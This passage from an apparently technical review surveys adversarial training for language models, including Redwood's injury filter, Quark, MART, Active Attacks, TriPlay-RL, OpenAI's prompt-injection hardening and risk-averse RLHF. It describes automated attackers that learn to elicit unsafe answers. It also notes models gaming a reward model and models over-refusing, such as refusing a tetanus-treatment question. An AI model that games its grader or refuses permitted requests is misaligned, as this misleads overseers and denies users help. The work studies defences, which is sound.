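There are also reasons to expect little improvement. An attacker needs only one text that gets through, however strange, while the ordinary failure rate depends on the sentences that the generator tends to write. Suppose the filter's ordinary blind spots let through 3 outputs in 100,000, and the odd phrasings that attackers discover would come up on their own once in a billion outputs. Fixing all of those phrasings would force attackers to search for longer, but the ordinary rate would fall only from 3.0001 to 3.0000 in 100,000. Redwood considered accepting only continuations that the generator might plausibly write, but decided against it,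 partly because the extra rule would have slowed the contractors down and partly because it wanted a filter that would also work in unusual situations.

The classifier may have learned to recognise the attacks more than the injuries. Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), suspected in the follow-up *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that much of the gain came from telltale signs of the contractors' style. When the threshold was raised to 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held out for validation, although most of them described injuries. It had evidently not learned to identify these injuries with any confidence. Under the strict threshold it didn't need to, because a text is blocked if its score rises from just 0.1% to 0.3%.

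*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) found a similar split in a larger experiment on another task. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to write reading-comprehension questions either with a bonus for fooling a model or with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a broad set of ordinary ones. Redwood's filter, by contrast, did not get visibly worse on ordinary stories.

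More rounds might narrow the gap. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) hypothesized that after many rounds of attack and retraining, the benefit would extend to tests not designed to fool the model. Redwood updated its classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, and many of them found a trick that worked and kept repeating it. dmz thought that frequent retraining would have forced them to look for other tricks.

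### The cost of filtering every output

The generator's own failure probability stayed at 2.4% throughout the project, so the low rates apply only while the filter is running. Filtering also requires extra draws for every output and a classifier score for each draw.

Redwood Research had looked into using reinforcement learning to train the generator to work without a filter, and concluded that the main benefit would be to save computation. It suggested an easier way to do this, which was to make the generator safe 99.9% of the time with normal reinforcement learning and build the classifier into the same network as an extra output. The system would then rarely need to generate a second sample, and filtering would add perhaps 0.1% to the computation. Redwood didn't build this, and later added a note that it no longer completely stood by its reasoning on such questions.

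AI companies now run filters of this general kind on their chatbots, but these reject far fewer harmless outputs. A story generator can draw another sentence without the user noticing, whereas a chatbot's user sees a refusal, so rejecting a quarter of harmless outputs would be unacceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares filters for Anthropic's Claude models at thresholds that refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic's first version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic has since reduced the extra computation to about 1%, with 0.05% of harmless queries refused. One way to reduce computation is to screen traffic first with linear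 probes, very simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that combining these with separate classifiers both reduced computation and made the filter harder to get around.

### Redwood's later view

The researchers soon became more critical of their own project. Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing", since the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. Redwood Research added a correction to the top of its original announcement, saying that the announcement's tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". In September, dmz wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. He said adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated the most blatant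 failures. He did not think this showed that the approach fails, because poor choices in the training process could also explain the results.

Years later, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discussed how much the work resembled the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed. Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little influence. He had asked Ethan Perez whether it had helped with Anthropic's classifiers, and Perez said it hadn't helped much.

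dmz also listed changes for another attempt. Contractors should get paid for finding the most blatant failures, since the instruction to push the score as low as possible had drawn them towards ambiguous ones. The definition of an injury should cover only vivid descriptions, so that a model could not fail merely by misunderstanding a hint. And the end product should be a fine-tuned generator, so that the model writing the stories would itself have to learn to avoid injuries.

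## Quark and MART: sorting samples by reward and teaching the good answers

Quark and MART change the generating model itself, whereas Redwood Research left its story generator unchanged and filtered its output. Both methods use the model's bad samples, Quark as labelled examples and MART to identify dangerous prompts, but neither has a training step that directly lowers the probability of a bad text.

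### Quark: a label for each level of reward

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write less toxic text. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample an output for each training prompt, score it, and add it to a pool.
2. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into equal groups. Each group has its own label, a new token that goes in front of the prompt.
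3. Train the model to produce each text in the pool when given its prompt and its label.
4. Sample new outputs with the top label in front of every prompt, add them to the pool, and return to step 2.

In use, the software always supplies the top label. Training maximises

average over labels k, and over outputs y in group k, of (log p(y | x, k) − c × Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p))

The first term is the ordinary language-modeling objective, with the label as part of the input. All labels count equally, so the model trains on as many texts from the worst group as from the best. The second term is a KL penalty, which sums the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over every position in the text. Lu and colleagues set c to 0.05. The usual RLHF penalty has p and p₀ the other way round. With p₀ first, the penalty is largest when the trained model gives very little probability to tokens to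 which the original model gave high probability.

Quark's main experiment used 85,000 prompts known to draw toxic text from language models, and sorted the samples into five groups by reward. The reward came from Google's Perspective API, which rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. The evaluation used 25 sampled continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. The table also gives results for story-writing prompts, which Quark had not trained on. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency, and is low when a larger GPT-2 model assigns the text high probability. Diversity is the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words divided by the length of the text.

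| Model | Prompts with a toxic text among 25 | Perplexity | Diversity | Story prompts with a toxic text among 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 | 61.0% |
| DExperts, which steers word choice during generation | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | 15.6% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 | 1.8% |

Quark reduced toxicity slightly more than PPO did and lost less fluency. The toxicity advantage was less clear in human ratings. Raters comparing pairs of texts judged Quark's less toxic than the original model's 21% of the time and more toxic 7% of the time. Compared with PPO's texts, Quark's were rated less toxic 12% of the time and more toxic 12% of the time on the toxicity prompts, and 15% and 8% on the story prompts.

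### What the bad samples contribute

Lu and colleagues also tried training on the top group alone. The share of prompts with a toxic text fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%, but diversity dropped from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. They suspect the model overfitted to the texts in the top group. When they also removed the labels, which made the method close to ordinary rejection sampling, the model still produced a toxic text for 14.6% of prompts. Training on the labelled bad samples therefore seems to have kept the model's writing varied but left it slightly more toxic.

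Quark also trains the model to write toxic text when the bottom label is present. A bad output becomes less likely under the top label only because the texts in the top group become more likely. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the bottom labels' parameters before releasing a model so that nobody can request that kind of text, though they don't claim that this removes the behaviour completely.

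Their experiment on repetitive text suggests what this indirect approach misses. They compared Quark with unlikelihood training, an existing method that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. Before either kind of training, about 69% of word pairs in the output were repeats. Quark reduced this to 40%, unlikelihood training to 24%, and the two together to 19%. Human raters gave the combination an overall score of 3.87, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training and 2.77 for Quark. Repetition is unusually easy to reduce directly because a program can identify each repeated token, whereas toxicity is a property of the whole text.

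All of these failures were common. If every test prompt had the same failure probability, a 52% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would correspond to a 2.9% chance per output, and a 3.5% chance would correspond to 0.14%. The probability varies between prompts, so the true average rates per output are higher. The published averages mix prompts that often drew toxic text with prompts that rarely did, so we can't tell from them whether rare failures became rarer.

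There is some reason to doubt it. A fixed threshold can leave the bottom group empty, whereas sorting by rank always puts a fifth of the pool there, however good the policy is. If a policy fails once in 10,000 outputs, one output for each of the 85,000 prompts would include eight or nine failures, but the bottom group would hold 17,000 texts. The bottom label would then mostly mark text that is a little worse than average. The pool keeps its old samples, so failures that were common before training stay available as examples, but a failure that was rare from the start has few examples there.

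### MART: two safety thresholds and one for helpfulness

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters to follow instructions, and made an attacker and a target from it. The attacker learns to write prompts that draw unsafe answers, while the target learns to answer those prompts well. The attacker starts from about 1,700 hostile prompts written by people. Given one of these, it writes a new prompt with a similar topic and style.

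In each round, the attacker writes new prompts and the target answers them. Two reward models then score every answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The selection rule is short:

- If the safety score is below the attack threshold, the prompt counts as a successful attack and goes into the attacker's training data.
- Otherwise, if the answer is above a second safety threshold and also above a helpfulness threshold, the prompt and answer go into the target's training data.
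- Everything else goes unused.

Ge and colleagues got the best results for the target with a safety threshold of 0.8 and a helpfulness threshold of 0.4. Their three scored examples each end up in a different place:

| Request | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of swear words, so that parents know what not to say | Gives the list in English and Spanish | 0.02 | 0.61 | Prompt trains the attacker |
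| A tweet saying that a named person must be on hard drugs because everyone in San Francisco is | Calls this a harmful stereotype and refuses | 0.91 | 0.27 | None |
| Questions for an accountant about skipping taxes | Says that this is illegal, then lists questions about legal ways to save | 0.91 | 0.85 | Answer trains the target |

The second answer is as safe as the third, so a rule based on safety alone would have kept both. A target model trained under that rule could do well by refusing everything. The helpfulness threshold keeps blunt refusals out of the training data.

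The attacker trains on pairs of successful prompts, with an older prompt as the input and the new one derived from it as the output, so it learns to write prompts like those that recently worked. Ge and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data into its training to preserve its conversational ability. The target trains only on the new prompts and its own selected answers, and the next round begins with both updated models.

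### Results over four rounds

Ge and colleagues counted an answer as a violation if its safety score was below 0.5. They tested the target on 752 held-out prompts of their own, on 2,312 hostile prompts from Anthropic, and on the attacker's new prompts in each round:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
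| Anthropic's | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On Meta's own prompts, the violation rate measured by the reward model fell by 84.7%. Human raters found a smaller drop of about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Compared with the human ratings, the reward model overstated the violation rate before training and understated it afterwards. Ge and colleagues had worried about this because the same reward model selected the training data and graded the results, so training could teach the target to satisfy the reward model without becoming equally safe. On Anthropic's prompts, the human-rated violation rate fell from 12.1% to 4.9%, and the reward model still flagged more violations than the human raters after training. ARES, a later method, tries to repair both the reward model and the policy.

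The target model stayed about as helpful as before. Its helpfulness scores on 480 ordinary questions were 3–4% lower after the fourth round than after the first, and its scores on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 instructions, barely changed. Human raters judged only safety, so these helpfulness scores come from the same reward model that selected the training answers.

MART also measured only common failures. Its violation rate of 4.8% on 752 prompts amounts to 36 violations, and a prompt that produces an unsafe answer once in 10,000 samples would almost certainly have passed.

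### When good answers ran short

In the first round, the target was still so unsafe that few of its answers passed both thresholds. Ge and colleagues used context distillation because they didn't want to lower the thresholds and accept worse answers. They put a warning in front of each prompt, saying that people may ask for unsafe content and that the model should identify the dangers and avoid a direct response. This produced safer answers, which then went through the same selection. In later rounds the warning no longer helped, and could make answers worse by making the model too cautious.

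By the last round, the target's answers were changing little between rounds, and few new ones were worth adding. So for that round, Ge and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). When more than one answer passed, they picked one at random.

MART stopped after the fourth round. By then only about 10% of the attacker's prompts succeeded, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round, and the researchers thought further progress would need human red-teamers or other kinds of attack. Training data ran short while the failure rate was still very high, though that rate was measured on prompts the attacker had written specifically to cause failures.

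### Which prompts and which answers gain

MART concentrates the target's training on dangerous topics, because each new prompt is a variation on an attack that worked. Within those topics, though, the training examples come disproportionately from prompts that the target already answers well. If the only answer to a prompt is unsafe, the prompt goes to the attacker, and the target learns nothing from it in that round. Suppose the target gives a usable answer 5% of the time on one prompt and 90% on another. With one sample each, the easier prompt is 18 times as likely to supply a training example, but with ten samples each, it is only about 2.5 times as likely. Context distillation also helps with the hard prompts by making the target more likely to answer them well at least once.

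No unsafe answer ever appears in the target's training data. Its probability falls only because the probability of other answers rises. How strong this pressure is follows from the identity that Davis and Recht derived for correct answers. If the developer keeps every output that isn't a failure, raising the log-probability of the kept outputs follows the gradient

∇ log(1 − Z) = −∇Z / (1 − Z)

When Z is small, this is almost exactly −∇Z, so common failures outweigh rare ones, as they do under a fixed penalty. A filter that removes one text in 10,000 leaves a training set nearly identical to what the policy was already writing. Training on the good outputs therefore can't correct for rarity the way training against filtered bad outputs can, at least with enough samples.

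MART's thresholds are stricter than this, which leaves some extra room for training to make dangerous answers rarer. Suppose that 60% of the target's answers to a prompt pass both thresholds and 0.01% are dangerous. If training raises the share of good answers to 99% and all other answers shrink in proportion, dangerous answers become 40 times rarer. But they make up only 0.025% of the answers that good ones displace. The rest are refusals and mediocre replies, and nothing in the training data ensures that the share of dangerous answers falls as fast as the share of these. Training also has very little left to gain once good answers reach 99%.

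### Active Attacks: resetting the attacker

An attacker that trains on its own successes tends to keep repeating them. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that attackers trained by reinforcement learning settled on one type of request, such as ways to find someone's home address. To counter this, they stored every prompt that drew an answer scored above a threshold by a safety classifier. At intervals, they told the target to refuse the stored prompts and fine-tuned it on those refusals. They then reset the attacker to its original state, so it had to find new attacks against a target on which the old ones no longer worked. The variety of the attacks stopped growing after about five rounds.

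They tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the collected prompts, the models resisted 99.7% of attacks on average, compared with 91.0% for the best earlier method, GFlowNet. GFlowNet trains an attacker to sample many kinds of successful prompt. These averages include two sets of weak attacks that the models already resisted about 98% of the time before fine-tuning, so testing each method's attacks against the other's defence is more informative. On the smallest model, 31.28% of the new method's attacks got past the GFlowNet defence, while 0.07% of GFlowNet's attacks got past the new one. Across all four models, the averages were about 28% and 0.2%. The periodic fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time.

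Yun and colleagues tested one of the fine-tuned models on six general benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and school mathematics. It did slightly better than the original on five and slightly worse on one. These benchmarks don't count refusals of harmless requests. The method looks risky in this respect because it has no helpfulness threshold and pairs every stored prompt with a refusal. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack is "What is the treatment of choice for tetanus patients?", which the classifier had labelled as specialised advice. Learning to refuse such questions improves a model's defence rate while making it less useful.

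### TriPlay-RL: three grades of answer

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a safe, helpful answer more than a refusal. An unsafe answer earns −1, a plain refusal 0, and an answer that is both safe and helpful 1. An attacker, a defender, and an evaluator that assigns the grades take turns training. The evaluator learns from the majority votes of several other models. All three train with GRPO, so an unsafe answer that turns up among the samples loses probability directly, unlike in MART.

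After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailBreakBench, two public benchmarks for safety. Its scores in coding, science, mathematics and following instructions stayed within one point of the original model's. The largest drop at any model size was about two points, in mathematics, for the 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues think that rewarding helpful answers protected these abilities, since they used no general training data.

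The grades in the two smaller versions were unreliable. After training, the evaluator with 4 billion parameters chose the right grade 56% of the time, compared with 98% for the one with 14 billion.

The reward also gives little protection against rare failures. A defender that always refuses a certain prompt scores 0, while one that answers helpfully 99% of the time and dangerously 1% of the time averages 0.98. Answering scores higher than refusing until half of the answers are dangerous. That may be a reasonable trade for a request about swear words, but the penalty of 1 for a dangerous answer would have to be far larger for a request about weapons.

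When Tan and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, with no penalty for repeating itself, its prompts became almost identical. These prompts succeeded 98.2% of the time against a weak model, but only 0.2% of the time against a better-defended one. With a changing defender and the penalty, the success rates were 85.4% and 6.6%. A changing defender may not be enough by itself to keep attacks varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training both sides together with GRPO tends to make the attacks less varied, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. *CHASE* (2026), another method of this kind, had to deal with attackers that exploited flaws in their reward and defenders that lost their usefulness. It hardens the defender in two stages to keep it useful.

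### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about the agent in the company's web browser. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find such instructions and used them in adversarial training. It told users, in a passage quoted by ITPro, that it was "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". MART also selects inputs for training because the model failed on them.

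*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version. OpenAI trained an attacker against many defending models at once, using about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the attacker's prompts in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. For some of the attacks, the researchers measured each attack's success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. This split tests whether resistance to weak attacks carries over to strong ones, though a developer who wanted to train on the worst cases would train on the stronger half instead. The resistance largely carried over. On the held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted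 more than half of the attempts in every category, and up to 89% in some.

Resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections (those in the conversation itself), averaged over all attempts. OpenAI also tested for unnecessary refusals and says normal capabilities were unaffected.

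OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits "new robustness safety training techniques" with making GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not describe them. OpenAI also retested Astra on jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic emphasizes good answers when describing how it trains Claude. It says it aligns the model using documents that reflect Claude's constitution (the company's written principles for it), demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks. Each made Claude misbehave less often in unfamiliar tests designed to elicit misbehavior. Anthropic also found that improving the quality of the responses in the training data brought consistent and surprising gains.

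## Risk-averse RLHF: training on the worst part of each batch

A filter with a fixed threshold selects fewer outputs to train on as the policy improves. Risk-averse RLHF instead trains on the lowest-scoring fraction of each batch, so it always has outputs to train on, though they may not be failures.

### A threshold that moves with the policy

Risk-averse methods usually aim to raise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward of the worst fraction a of outcomes. With a = 0.05, it is the average over the worst 5%. If q is the reward that marks off this fraction, so that a share a of outcomes score q or less, then

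CVaR = average of r over outcomes with r ≤ q

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, proposed a way to estimate the gradient of this quantity from samples. The developer draws a batch, keeps the worst fraction a, and moves the parameters in the direction

average over the kept samples of (r − q) × ∇ log p(y | x)

This is REINFORCE with q as the baseline. No kept sample scores above q, so the multiplier is never positive, and training lowers the probability of every kept sample except those exactly at q. Those get a multiplier of zero because if one becomes rarer, another output with almost the same reward takes its place in the tail, and the tail's average stays the same. If an output five points below q becomes rarer, its replacement scores five points higher, which raises the tail's average.

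Here are two batches of ten, with a = 0.3. The second comes from a better policy:

| Rewards in the batch | Kept | Multipliers | CVaR | Kept with a fixed threshold of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −6 | −1, −2, −6 | 0, −1, −5 | −3 | −6 |
| 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0, −1, −1 | 1.3 | none |

In the second batch the threshold has risen from −1 to 2, and training now pushes down two outputs that may be perfectly acceptable.

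As with Quark's bottom group, ranking does little to concentrate training on rare failures. If failures score lowest and Z is below a, they make up Z/a of the kept samples, which is one in 3,000 with a = 0.3 and Z at one in 10,000. The penalty for each failure also stays the same as failures become rarer. In the average over the whole batch, it is (q − r)/a points, or about 27 points for a failure that scores eight below the threshold. CVaR training therefore behaves much like the fixed penalty described earlier. Failures would fill the whole tail only if a were as small as Z, and a batch would then need about 1/Z samples to have even one output in its tail.

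### Why training shouldn't start with the worst samples

Training on the worst samples from the start can fail altogether. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simple maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, one time in five, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. This path has the higher average return, but a longer path that avoids the guard does better in the worst cases.

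The standard CVaR algorithm, set to the worst 5% of episodes, never learned to take the long path. The agent took it in up to half of the training episodes, but these went well, so none was among the worst 5%. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

Worse, in most training steps the worst 5% contained only episodes in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. These all had a return of −32, so q was −32, every multiplier was zero, and learning stopped. This happens whenever more than a fraction a of outcomes share the lowest score. Larger batches don't help, because they make it more certain that the tail contains only those outcomes. If a quarter of outcomes share the lowest score, a is 5%, and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance that even one batch in a million steps has a higher score in its tail is less than one in ten million.

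A complete standstill is unlikely in RLHF because a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score. It could happen with pass-or-fail grades. If 40% of answers fail and a is 0.3, for example, every kept answer has the same failing grade. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook the problem because they assume continuous rewards. The milder problem affects text of any kind, because a policy that trains only on its worst outputs learns what to avoid but gets no examples of what to write instead.

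Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. The first is a soft-risk schedule, which starts training on all the samples and gradually narrows to the worst fraction a. The second is a sampler that learns which conditions in the environment lead to bad outcomes and produces them more often, with importance weights to correct for the oversampling. In the maze, the sampler made guards more common and their penalties larger. The schedule alone failed there. The agent saw both paths but learned the short one, as an ordinary agent would. It learned the long path when the sampler was added to the schedule.

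The sampler also helped with a rare danger in a driving game, where the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in only 0.2% of its moves. Greenberg and colleagues controlled the other car, so they could make sharp manoeuvres more common in training. The resulting agent avoided the rare accidents that an ordinarily trained agent had, and its CVaR cost, with a at 1%, was 28% lower. In text generation, the nearest equivalent is choosing which prompts to train on, but no such setting makes a language model produce a particular rare output to an ordinary prompt.

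### RA-RLHF: from full batches to the worst fraction

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, brought the schedule to language models and left out the sampler. Their method, RA-RLHF, draws a batch of prompts, generates one output for each, scores the outputs, and runs ordinary PPO on the lowest-scoring ones. The number kept, out of a batch of B, depends on the update number m:

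- up to update i₀, all B
- from then until a fraction ρ of the run is over, B × (1 − K × (m − i₀)), rounded up
- after that, B × a, rounded up

K is chosen so that the number falls at a steady rate and arrives at B × a on time. Take a batch of 100, a = 0.3, and the timing of the film-review experiment, which had 194 updates, a warm start of 30 and ρ = 0.95. The decline then lasts from update 30 to update 185, and K is 0.7/155, or about 0.0045. The batch loses roughly one output every two updates:

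| Update | Outputs kept out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 100 |
| 50 | 91 |
| 100 | 69 |
| 150 | 46 |
| 185 to 194 | 30 |

Only the last ten updates train on the worst 30 outputs alone. Over the whole run, the policy trains on about 69% of what it generates, so RA-RLHF is closer to ordinary RLHF than you would expect from its objective. The actual experiments used a batch size of 128, with a set to 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for toxic comments.

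The update also differs from the CVaR gradient. PPO compares each output with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and Chaudhary and colleagues then rescale these comparisons so that they average zero. The better of the kept outputs therefore get a positive multiplier, and training makes them more likely. This gives the policy some examples to move towards, but it can raise the probability of a bad text just because the other kept texts were worse.

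Chaudhary and colleagues also guarded against blindness to success by starting from a model they had already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. With this starting point, the full-batch phase may have mattered little. Shortening that phase from 30 updates to one, with a at 0.4, changed the average reward on film reviews from 1.57 to 1.62.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

The main experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on three tasks. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and to continue Wikipedia comments (from a dataset called Jigsaw) and web text (from RealToxicityPrompts) without toxicity. Outputs were at most 48 tokens long. Existing classifiers supplied the rewards and also graded the results. The table gives average scores on the hardest test prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs where available:

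| Model | Film reviews | Perplexity on film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 44.0 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on good text | −2.47 | 39.6 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 (± 0.37) | 44.3 | 1.69 (± 0.03) | 2.56 (± 0.08) |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 (± 0.51) | 47.4 | 2.06 (± 0.06) | 2.83 (± 0.05) |

RA-RLHF did best on all three tasks. The improvement is clear for toxicity, but for film reviews, where the runs varied much more, the gap of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error.

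Unlike in the Quark experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated perplexity by measuring how well each model predicted a fixed set of real positive reviews, so a higher figure means that the model has drifted further from ordinary writing. RA-RLHF's perplexity was about 7% higher than ordinary RLHF's. Smaller values of a increased both the reward and the perplexity. Lowering a from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The film reviews had the same variety of word pairs under RA-RLHF and ordinary RLHF.

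These scores are weak evidence of whether the text made sense. One prompt described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and ended at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier rewarded the change of tone, and the reward did not depend on whether the review was consistent.

Chaudhary and colleagues also trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on film reviews, in a single run with a batch size of 8. A 24-hour limit on the server stopped the run after 70% of the training data. To save memory, they used the fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference for the KL penalty. The score on the hardest prompts was −1.11, compared with −1.51 for ordinary RLHF, and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. The average reward over all test prompts also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24. A single run on RealToxicityPrompts with GPT-2 showed the same pattern, with the average rising from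 4.29 to 4.58.

It is odd that RA-RLHF, which targets the worst cases, also beats ordinary RLHF on the average, which is what ordinary RLHF trains for. Perhaps the ordinary runs were too short to reach their best average, or RA-RLHF moved the model further from where it started. Chaudhary and colleagues think RA-RLHF's higher perplexity reflects more aggressive changes, and their KL controller measured divergence only on the kept outputs. The data may also have helped on the toxicity tasks, because toxic prompts made up 30% of the training set but half of the test set, which favors a method that concentrates on hard prompts. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain comes from the selection itself.

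### Hard prompts and rare outputs

The "tail" in these results is a set of prompts. For film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues took 5,000 random test prompts, scored each before the model continued it, and averaged the model's results on those that scored −2.5 or lower. Such prompts are common. More than 1,800 of the 25,000 test reviews, about 7%, had openings that scored below −2.8. The average therefore measures how well the model handles a hostile opening, not how often it writes something terrible after an ordinary one.

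Training has the same emphasis, because a batch contains one output per prompt. Suppose 30 prompts out of 100 are hostile and their continuations usually score around −2, while continuations of the other 70 usually score around 2. With a = 0.3, nearly all the samples kept from each batch will be continuations of hostile prompts. If an ordinary prompt gets an unusually bad continuation that scores −1, the policy won't train on it, because the usual continuations of hostile prompts score lower. A continuation that scores −6 would be kept, but few batches would contain one, and the update would also include 29 others.

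To look for rare failures on ordinary prompts, a developer has to rank several outputs to the same prompt against each other. Zhao and colleagues consider RA-RLHF the earlier work closest to theirs. They see it as a variant of the baseline in which they sample bad outputs from the policy itself.

### Risk-conditioned fine-tuning

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to each prompt separately. It also trains a single model whose risk level the user can set at any time, whereas RA-RLHF needs a new training run for each risk level.

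Their reward includes the KL penalty, so an output's score is G = r − c × log(p/p₀). To avoid ranking, they use a standard formula that turns the threshold into something to optimise:

CVaR = the largest value, over all η, of η − (average of max(η − G, 0)) / a

The best η is the quantile q. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and the second by that amount times the share of outputs below η, divided by a. The two increases are equal when the share of outputs below η is a. In the first batch of ten above, with no KL penalty, η = −1 gives an average shortfall of 0.6. The result is −1 − 0.6/0.3 = −3, which matches the CVaR found by ranking. Setting η to 1 gives a lower value, −3.7.

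A small network predicts η from the prompt and the risk level. It trains together with the policy, in these two directions:

threshold network: average of (1 − 1[G ≤ η]/a) × ∇η

policy: average of (η − max(η − G, 0)/a − (c/a) × 1[G ≤ η]) × ∇ log p(y | x, a)

The first raises the threshold when the share of outputs below it is less than a, and lowers it when the share is greater. In the second, the leading η is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels out on average. An output above the threshold therefore gets no push, while one below it is pushed down in proportion to its shortfall. With a at 0.1 and c at 0.05, an output two points below the threshold has a multiplier of −20.5, of which −0.5 comes from the KL penalty.

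*Return Capping* (2025) uses the same algebra but keeps every sample, counting any return above a cap as equal to the cap. It proves that this is equivalent to optimising CVaR if the cap is set correctly. The policy can still learn from its best attempts, which reduces blindness to success.

For each prompt, Liu and colleagues drew 32 outputs and picked a risk level at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At a risk level of 0.1, about three of the 32 outputs fall below a correct threshold on average. A learned threshold doesn't select a fixed share of each group, as ranking would, so in about 3% of groups no output falls below it. A failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs would appear in about 0.3% of groups.

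A small additional network uses the risk level, a, to mix five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers. This added about 1% to the parameters of the smallest model and 8% to its training time. Stating the risk level in the prompt worked less well.

### Scores at different risk levels

Liu and colleagues tested the models at risk levels absent from training. They sampled 64 outputs per test prompt and averaged the rewards of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. This measures a tail of outputs to the same prompt, as RA-RLHF's tests did not, though even the narrowest tail contains 13 outputs out of 64. One task, Safe-RLHF, consists of requests in 19 categories of harm, and a separate model scores how harmless the answers are:

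| Policy | Pythia-70M: worst 20% / 80% | Pythia-2.8B: worst 20% / 80% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: worst 20% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 / −2.38 | −2.78 / −2.33 | −2.70 / −2.26 |
| RA-RLHF trained at a = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 5.62 / 8.79 | 5.68 / 8.86 |
| RA-RLHF trained at a = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 8.53 / 9.19 | 8.59 / 9.25 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested level | 8.58 / 9.21 | 8.57 / 9.35 | 8.63 / 9.42 |
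| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 / 9.19 | 8.61 / 9.38 | 8.68 / 9.44 |

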